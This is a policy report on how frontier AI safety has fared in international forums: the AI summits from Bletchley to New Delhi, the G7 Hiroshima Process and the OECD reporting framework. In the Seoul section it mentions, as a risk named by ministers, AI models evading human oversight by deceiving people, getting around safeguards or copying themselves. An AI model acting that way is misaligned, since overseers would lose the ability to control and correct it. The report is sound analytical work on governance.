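# Keeping frontier AI safety on the international agenda: the UN, the G7, the OECD, the AI summits and the inclusion of developing countries

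## What is meant by a global dialogue on frontier AI safety?

Here, "global dialogue on frontier AI safety" means the international discussion of the dangers of the most capable AI systems. It takes place across a series of AI summits and three older institutions, and no single body runs it. The summits began in November 2023, when the United Kingdom brought 27 other countries and the European Union together at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. The governments there promised an "inclusive global dialogue" on AI. Seoul hosted the next summit in 2024, followed by Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and Geneva will host another in June 2027. Over the same years, the G7 (a group of seven rich democracies), the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies that writes policy standards) and the United Nations also took up the subject. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance,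 a meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026, is only one part of this wider discussion.

### Frontier AI and frontier AI safety

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes some narrow systems with equally dangerous capabilities, though the term ordinarily refers to the general-purpose models. Because the standard for frontier models rises as the technology improves, an agreement about them covers a different set of systems each year, even if its text stays the same. A model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026, although it can still do any harm it could do then.

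Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent frontier AI models from causing severe harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The governments at Bletchley worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They treated bias, privacy and transparency as problems of AI in general, so those subjects fall outside frontier safety in the strict sense.

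Some participants at Bletchley were dissatisfied with that boundary. The UK government, as host, reported in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that participants disagreed about which risks to prioritise, and that some wanted governments to tackle discrimination, false narratives and AI-enabled crime as urgently as frontier risks.

They did agree that a single summit could not resolve the matter, and the pace of the technology supports that view. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In METR's original series, the length of tasks that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows about eightfold in a year, which is roughly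 the interval between summits. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

There is disagreement about how far such figures apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. METR's newer tests partly support him. Models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. But Naam's data still show growth between June and October 2026, though at a slower rate. Either way, a text that governments write around one year's models will be poorly suited to those released the next year.

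### What governments promised at Bletchley

Three passages of the Declaration address who should take part in international discussions of AI. On AI in general, the governments resolved to work together "in an inclusive manner" through existing international fora and other initiatives. On frontier risks, they resolved to work together more closely and to bring in "further countries", so that they could understand the dangers and respond where necessary. They planned to do this in the fora that already existed and at later AI safety summits. Near the end, they resolved to "sustain an inclusive global dialogue" that involves existing fora and initiatives, and to continue research on frontier AI safety.

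The two passages make different promises. The sentence about an inclusive global dialogue opens with AI's positive potential and wider cooperation on AI, and mentions frontier safety only as a subject for research. A government that filled this dialogue with discussion of health care, farming or access to computing power would be keeping its word. The promise to widen cooperation on frontier risks in particular is in the other passage, where the governments referred to "further countries" without committing to include all of them.

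The Declaration does not name the G7, the OECD or any UN body. The governments did not define "inclusive", or settle who would choose the further countries or who would pay for officials from poorer states to attend. The only date in the text is 2024, when they hoped to meet again. The language on development is weaker still. The governments "welcome" policies that "could help" developing countries with capacity-building, which means acquiring the skills, computing power, data and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. The Declaration includes no funding for this, although the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa at the same summit.

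The vague wording probably made the text easier to join. China and the United States both joined, as did Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and more precise wording might have lost some of them. New Zealand could join almost a year later, in October 2024, without anyone reopening the text.

### The fora and their rules

The bodies that host this dialogue work by very different rules, and the AI summits have the fewest. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes that the summits were held regularly without any formal structure and depend heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and secure commitments. The G7 is almost as informal. It has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and the country that holds the yearly presidency sets the priorities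 (Government of Canada, *Canada and the G7*). Its leaders close each summit with a joint communiqué and accompanying reports and work plans (*About G7*).

The OECD is a treaty organisation with a permanent staff. Its 38 members send ambassadors to a governing Council, while Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa take part in policy discussions as non-member "Key Partners", according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. The Council acts by mutual agreement, which the blog post *Decision-making in the OECD* (2018) explains as meaning that no member objects, though any member may abstain. The Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, or Recommendations, which the OECD's description of its legal instruments defines as political commitments without legal force. The OECD's 2019 text on AI is a Recommendation.

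Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly, but they adopt most resolutions by consensus after informal negotiation (United Nations, *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*). A Security Council decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it unless it is procedural (United Nations, *Voting System*). All UN members must comply with the Council's decisions (United Nations, *Peace and Security*).

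| Forum | Members | How they decide | Kind of output | Secretariat | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites; 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley | No fixed procedure; each government chooses whether to join a text | Declarations, company pledges, a commissioned scientific report | None; the host organises | None |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Consensus | Communiqués, reports, work plans | None; the presidency does the work | None |
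| OECD | 38 countries, with the EU taking part | Mutual agreement | Recommendations, Decisions, data and analysis | Permanent, in Paris | Decisions bind members that did not abstain; Recommendations do not bind |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | One vote each; simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions; usually consensus | Resolutions | UN Secretariat | Recommendations to states; binding only on internal matters such as the UN budget |
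| UN Security Council | 15 states: China, France, Russia, the UK and the US permanently, and ten that the Assembly elects | Nine votes and no veto; no veto on procedure | Resolutions, statements, sanctions | UN Secretariat | Decisions bind all UN members |

No body in this table combines broad membership with the power to make binding decisions. The only body that can bind every state gives a veto to five of them, including the United States and China. Every state has a vote in the Assembly, but the Assembly can do little more than recommend. The OECD has expert staff and can bind its members, but some of the world's largest countries are not on its Council, and its members chose a non-binding instrument for AI.

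### Why governments did not found a new body

Scholars have proposed many models for a new institution, usually an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, a shared laboratory like the physics centre CERN, or a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate research. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that when UN members seriously discussed the matter at their Summit of the Future in 2024, they had "no appetite and even less money" for anything so ambitious. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI while it drafted its final report, so he saw these events up close but was not a detached observer.

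His broader explanation is that states build large institutions after disasters. The League of Nations followed one world war and the United Nations another, and the atomic agency came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He makes an exception for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments concluded quickly. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of that treaty's success to its clearly defined scope. The scope of the frontier AI problem is still disputed, which makes it hard to design an agency for it. The governments at Bletchley could not agree on how to rank the risks, and they reserved the right to regulate differently according to national circumstances.

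Using existing bodies also spares governments a long negotiation over membership, voting and funding. The Chair's Summary from Bletchley mentions several that participants suggested: the UN's advisory body, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an initiative that the OECD now hosts), the G20 group of large economies and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Governments later added new elements, including the UN Dialogue and a UN scientific panel of 40 experts, but attached them to an existing institution.

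Even a well-designed new agency would have faced the difficulty that, as Chesterman points out, a few private firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, states committed to keeping their own laws on digital technology consistent with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. States still have some power, since they can control markets and the supply of advanced chips. But the states with the most control over these firms are few, and a body in which all 193 UN members vote gives them no special role.

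### Small rooms and large ones

The Bletchley summit included many governments in a general agreement but fewer in the talks on testing models, and this tension has continued since. On 1 November, all the governments present agreed to the Declaration, which covered risk and cooperation in general terms. On 2 November, ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This group agreed that governments would develop their own capacity for testing and that the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had joined the Declaration but were not in this group.

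A small group can go into detail because its members know the technology, have developers within their borders, or can at least trust one another with sensitive information. It also faces fewer possible objections, which matters a lot when the group decides by consensus. Velasco and colleagues argued before the Paris summit that no forum other than the AI summit series was devoted to the most capable systems, and that a much wider agenda could draw the series into broader disputes, such as those over social media.

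A universal body can claim to speak for everyone, which has practical value as well as moral appeal. Chesterman thinks the strongest argument for including more states may be that rules on AI will only work if they are global, since companies can look for permissive jurisdictions and malicious users can hide their location. He cites a 2024 UN estimate that at least a hundred states belonged to none of the seven main international initiatives on AI. He also recalls that human rights law began with many states making shallow commitments, which deepened over decades. This precedent is encouraging, but few people who follow frontier AI expect to have that much time.

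### Four degrees of inclusion

The number of governments at a meeting is a poor guide to their influence. This report uses a rough working distinction between four degrees of inclusion, which none of the fora uses officially. A government may be present at the meeting. It may help set the agenda, so that the meeting discusses what it cares about. It may shape the text by drafting parts of it or by raising objections that change the wording. And it may have the staff, computing power and access it needs to apply an agreed standard at home, or to judge whether a developer's safety test was sound.

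Bletchley shows that a state can have some of these without the others. The African governments that attended joined the Declaration, but the UK had published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, two months earlier. The OECD's Key Partners can argue over a draft in committee, and may well improve it, but the Council adopts the final version without them. In the General Assembly, every state has a formal right to the first three, though its diplomats may not be able to use that right fully in practice. The four also don't have to be acquired in order. China has frontier developers and considerable expertise but no seat in the G7.

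The means to check a result may be the hardest to acquire, and even specialists do not always have them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with access to internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* that METR compared the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of a standard capability index. METR concluded that the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

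ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who conceded that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger. He may be right, but officials in other countries have only a number and must decide whom to believe. Some governments can question a developer themselves through a safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models or researches their risks, but others have no such body. Participants at Bletchley had already raised the broader problem that developing countries may have little access to the technology needed to build AI but will still feel its effects.

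## How have the AI summits treated frontier safety as more countries joined?

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI. The declaration that 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 did not mention frontier AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

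Wider participation does not by itself explain why safety faded at the AI summits. Participation did not grow steadily, and the texts did not weaken in step with it. In Seoul, the larger of two groups of governments endorsed the stronger text on frontier risk. A larger group does have to find wording that more governments can accept, and some of the newcomers may care more about getting access to AI than about what the next model can do.

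### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government chose the guests for the Bletchley summit and set its stated purpose, which was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The governments attending warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system acts in ways its developers did not want and may struggle to correct. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and named testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. They also set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies suited to them.

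Six months later, the UK and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit. According to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, they kept the most advanced models at the top of the agenda but added talks on innovation and on sharing AI's benefits more equally. The summit lasted two days and involved two groups of governments. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, reproduces what each group agreed.

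On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, the same ten that had met the AI companies on the second day at Bletchley. The declaration has only one sentence on frontier AI, in which the leaders recognised the particular responsibility of its developers and noted a set of company pledges. They went further in an annex on the science of safety, where they planned to share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and create evaluations together. They also hoped to link their safety institutes in an international network.

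Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day. Their Ministerial Statement lists Mexico and New Zealand, which had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which had. The statement is much more specific about frontier risk than the leaders' declaration. The ministers named two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One was giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The other was the model's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission.

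The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, meaning the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They recognised that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage these risks and in promoting credible outside evaluation of models developed in their countries. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, all large or fast-growing developing countries, were among those that endorsed this statement. No later summit declaration goes nearly as far on frontier risk.

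Six of the Ministerial Statement's numbered paragraphs are about safety, four about innovation and three about inclusivity, which also gives a rough idea of how much of the agenda safety still occupied.

### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The pledges the leaders noted were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Singh and colleagues report that sixteen leading AI companies made them voluntarily. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the summit in France. The framework was to explain how the company would assess its models, at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, and how the company would stay below that point.

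Suppose a company decides that a model must not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. It tests the model for that ability during development and before release. If the model comes close to the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around the model, and tests again. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard is good enough.

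That last promise is the strongest commitment any company has made at a summit. Its weakness is that the company sets its own threshold, runs most of the tests and judges whether the safeguards work. The company was supposed to take account of outside views, including those of governments, but no government had to approve the result, and there was no penalty for abandoning it. Still, the pledges had a deadline and a definite product, which the governments' own commitments lacked, so outsiders could at least check in February 2025 whether a framework existed. A later section covers whether the companies kept their word.

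### Paris and the two refusals

France's AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, drew participants from over 100 countries and had a much broader agenda. The IEEE Computer Society lists three objectives for it: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for many kinds of users, environmentally sustainable AI, and an effective and inclusive framework for global governance. Participants could have discussed frontier models under any of these objectives, but none required them to.

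The copy of the resulting Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Some accounts give 57 countries, perhaps because of errors like those in the copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), which lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. That copy also lists signatories that are not states, including UNESCO, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face.

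Most of the Statement is about digital divides, jobs, energy and market concentration. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The participants also discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN Dialogue and the UN Scientific Panel. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, they praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. The Statement does not mention the thresholds, although ministers had hoped to have proposals for them by then.

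The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the text, for nearly opposite reasons. According to Singh and colleagues, the British government objected that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer also told reporters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", according to news agency journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill.

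The US gave no immediate reason. Singh and colleagues infer one from Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he called for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. The inference is reasonable, but his criticism of European rules does not fully explain why the US objected to a non-binding statement. Judging by what each country said, the UK wanted the text to say more about danger and the US wanted it to say less about restraint, so it would have been hard to satisfy both.

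### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country, and by far the largest. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. The organisers arranged the work under three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. One group dealt with "Safe and Trusted AI", and the other six covered skills, inclusion, resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

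Published figures conflict because the number of endorsements rose after the summit closed. The total was 88 on 21 February 2026 (86 countries and two organisations), according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought it to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 (90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency). Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus those two organisations, which seems to count the organisations twice.

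The official list includes all seven G7 countries, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. The text they agreed on is weak even by the standards of summit declarations. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the participants only "take note of" or "recognize" most of the initiatives it covers. In the passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", they agreed that it was important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better. They spoke well of industry's voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", but did not say what the security problem was.

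Singh and colleagues report that the working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and evaluating AI in the Global South. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the same project, renamed to avoid the word "safety". It contains tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. If governments maintain it, it could do some of the practical work of a safety programme.

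Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, also made new pledges by signing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group, a consultancy, also names Google, Microsoft, Cohere and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket as signatories. The companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test their systems in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

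Neither of these commitments requires a company to look for severe harm, set a limit or hold back a model, so Fortune (2026) was generous to call them "a pair of safety commitments". Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for TIME magazine, observed that the commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks. But the promise on languages has a precedent in Seoul, where ministers recognised that testing methods need to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Amharic or Tamil is a safety problem. The companies will decide whether the new tests cover safeguards or only how well the models perform.

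### The wording side by side

The table compares the main text from each summit. It has two columns for Seoul because the leaders and the ministers endorsed different documents.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |
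| Frontier AI | Defined, with its own agenda | One sentence, on developers' responsibility | Throughout the safety section | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Catastrophic harm | "serious, even catastrophic" | Not mentioned | "severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned | Models that could "evade human oversight" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
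| Testing | Safety testing and evaluations by developers; public testing capability | Only in the annex on safety science | Outside evaluations and shared testing guidelines | Only "audit", as part of a public-interest AI project | Shared "benchmarks"; no safety testing |
| AI divide | "digital divide" and "development gap" | "AI and digital divides" | "AI and digital divides"; joint research with developing countries | "digital divides"; capacity-building for developing countries | Affordable access for "all countries"; no mention of a divide |

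The table supports the count by Singh and colleagues but also shows its limits. Their figure of six for Paris seems to include "safe" as well as "safety", since the exact phrase "AI safety" occurs only twice in the Statement. The leaders in Seoul used the vocabulary of safety almost as often as the governments at Bletchley had, but wrote almost nothing about what frontier models might do. Frequent use of the word therefore doesn't show that a government has committed to much.

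Surprisingly, the bottom row, on the AI divide, shows that governments did not replace a firm promise on safety with a firm one on development. The New Delhi text has more on affordable access, open-source applications and skills than the earlier texts, but it does not contain the words "divide" or "developing countries" and has no funding or targets. The participants took note of a charter on spreading access to AI more widely. By Singh and colleagues' count, only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter.

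### Did widening the series dilute safety?

The best evidence for the dilution claim is how bland the New Delhi text is. Iran, Russia, Ukraine and the United States agreed on little in early 2026, and any government that disliked a passage could decline to endorse the text. A host that wants as many endorsements as possible has a strong reason to remove any passage that might lead a government to refuse. This would explain why the text is weak on nearly everything, including the subjects India cared about most.

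But the earlier summits don't fit the claim well. The main text from Paris, a year before New Delhi, no longer mentioned frontier AI, catastrophic harm or loss of control. France, which hosted the Paris summit and changed the agenda, is a G7 member with its own frontier developer, Mistral AI. It is hard to attribute the change to poorer countries joining, since India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had already endorsed strong language on frontier risk at both Bletchley and Seoul.

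The original participants did not object much either. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are also on the New Delhi list. If newcomers had forced safety out against the founders' wishes, some founders might have withheld their endorsement, or at least insisted on a stronger text among themselves, as they did on the second day at Bletchley.

The hosts' priorities explain more of the change in subject than the number of countries does. Each host designs the programme, names the summit and prepares the text. The series has no rules or secretariat, so nothing obliges a new host to continue the previous one's work. The UK wanted a summit on frontier safety, France wanted to talk about investment, energy and public-interest AI, and India wanted to talk about putting AI to use. France and India also invited far more countries, so the summits grew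 as their subject changed, and it is easy to mistake one change for the cause of the other.

American politics also changed. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration opposed international rules. In New Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Perrigo reported. The US still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and the wording helps to explain why it could. The declaration does not mention human rights or regulation, or use the word "governance", which appears throughout the Paris Statement. It refers instead to national sovereignty, national laws and measures led by industry. A declaration would probably have looked like this if a government had asked for one that the Trump administration could accept, but the evidence is circumstantial, since the finished text does not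 show who asked for which change.

The UK's position is harder to explain. In Paris, it complained that the text had too little on national security. A year later, it endorsed a text with a single vague sentence on security and nothing on how countries should govern AI together. Either it had lowered its standards or its stated objection in Paris was only part of its reasoning.

Both governments had also moved away from the word "safety" at home. Days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the US turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues read India's choice of "security" over "safety" as a broadening of the subject. Their reading has some merit, since a public body can test models for cyber and biological risks under either name, as the UK and US bodies do. But the summit texts changed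 in content as well as vocabulary. The New Delhi declaration does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or systems that escape human control in any wording.

The summit also led to over $200 billion in announced AI investments, by Singh and colleagues' count. Most of this came from two Indian conglomerates. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises pledged $100 billion by 2035. OpenAI was to partner with Tata Consultancy Services on a large new data centre. Perrigo thought the New Delhi summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host as a place for diplomacy. It was awkward for the government and the companies to warn about AI's dangers in the same week that they were announcing investments in it.

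The executives in New Delhi gave some warnings about frontier AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and talked about the danger of a global totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. But they mostly talked about India's prospects, and the hall was more than half empty because entry had been restricted at short notice. Governments left frontier safety out of the document they endorsed.

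Including more countries was therefore probably a minor cause of the weaker treatment of frontier safety in Paris and a larger one in New Delhi, where the search for signatories seems to have made the whole text vaguer. Even with far fewer countries in New Delhi, the new American position would probably have prevented a strong text on frontier safety, unless the others had been willing to go ahead without the US.

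### What the broader agenda brought in

Defenders of the New Delhi approach think this overlooks what the summit achieved. Singh and colleagues point out that the declaration had the widest support of any in the series. The US and the UK signed it after declining to sign in Paris, and so did Russia, which was not at Bletchley. They see this as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major discussion on technology and have the great powers accept them.

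The number of African states endorsing the summit texts rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi, although Nigeria and South Africa, which endorsed the Paris Statement, are missing from the latest list. India's framing also appealed to some people who work on AI's harms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and that she liked how it made talking about welfare and flourishing respectable.

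Hardly anyone asked these countries to join a safety agenda, which leaves a gap in the argument that such an agenda could not have attracted them. As far as the summit's record shows, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Bangladesh did not turn Bletchley down over its subject. The UK drew up a short list of countries, and the developing countries on it endorsed the text. The argument works much better for the United States after January 2025, which rejected one text and accepted a milder one. But the US was a founding participant and home to most frontier developers, so "broad access" is a poor description of what won it back.

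The new signatories have agreed to nothing about frontier risk, so a government that endorsed only the New Delhi text could oppose discussing loss of control at the next summit without contradicting itself. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the wider group has much influence anyway. He told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the US, with a little in China, that nothing forces those countries into a global conversation, and "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in".

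He is right about leverage over development. But the other countries still matter after a model is released, because its misuse can start or cause harm anywhere, and it helps to have officials in 90 capitals who know whom to call. Broad summits can build such contacts, but they have so far done little to direct them towards frontier safety.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit. President Guy Parmelin made the offer in New Delhi, calling Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" (Swissinfo, 2026). According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), his government had already secured the funding and prepared its plans in close collaboration with India.

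The summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The two priorities in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) are to seize AI's opportunities for prosperity and progress for all, and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority restores the word "safe", which had been dropped from the New Delhi text. But "safe use" covers a hospital checking its diagnostic software as well as a developer testing whether a model can escape oversight, and neither priority mentions frontier AI.

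In August 2026, the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva summit and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes a meeting of governments, international organisations, academics, businesses and civil society, with no sign of a return to Bletchley's short guest list. Singh and colleagues would like the Swiss to open talks on an institution modelled on CERN that could audit AI models independently and let developing countries take part in the testing.

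Gianotti has run a laboratory where scientists from rival states work together, which is useful experience if the governments want to have that conversation. If they name frontier AI in their declaration, it will be the first time since Seoul. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

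## What do the G7 and the OECD contribute, and what reaches non-members?

Like the AI summits, the G7 has no permanent staff, and its priorities can change with each presidency. It addressed this by handing its main project on advanced AI, the Hiroshima Process, to the OECD, whose staff have worked on it since 2024. The project's main product is a set of safety questions that companies answer voluntarily and publicly.

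### From principles to a reporting framework

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, as generative AI was spreading quickly. In December 2023, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), the G7's digital ministers adopted a policy framework. Its two main texts are a set of broad guiding principles for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for developers. The code, which has no legal force, encourages developers to take 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards.

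In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers promised to develop a way to monitor how companies applied the Hiroshima code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that they turned to the OECD for this. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and opened the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

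### What a company must answer

The 2025 version has 39 questions in seven sections. A company describes how it identifies risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes about its models, and how it governs itself and handles incidents. Shorter sections cover the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society. Most questions are open-ended. For example, the company must explain how it limits access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

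The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has no question specifically about biological weapons, loss of control or the point at which a company would stop development. The closest questions are about how the company classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and how it tests whether a model is fit to leave the development stage. A frontier developer can describe its plans for catastrophic risks in its answers, but it can also complete the form without mentioning them.

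The OECD's checks are administrative. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the company is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They may request supporting information that is not public, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem first.

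It is less clear who reads the reports. OECD analysts examined the first 20 in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. Business customers could use the reports to choose a supplier, and officials could use them to compare developers. But Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in the AI field and found that about half had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail. Companies were unsure whom they were writing for. The reports are hard to compare because 13 of the first 24 described company-wide practices, 10 combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on the company's models.

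### Who has filed

By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list had 60 reports from about 44 organisations in 11 countries.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
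| Total | 25 | 35 |

The only filer from a developing country is Infosys, a large Indian IT company, which filed in both years. A South Korean preparatory school has filed twice. France accounts for all of the net increase in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency. Its filers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company.

To attract this wider group, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. According to its announcement, the new version is designed to reach "beyond large model developers" and to be easier for small companies (OECD (2026)). It distinguishes between companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only use them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD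 (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, but fewer than half had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one.

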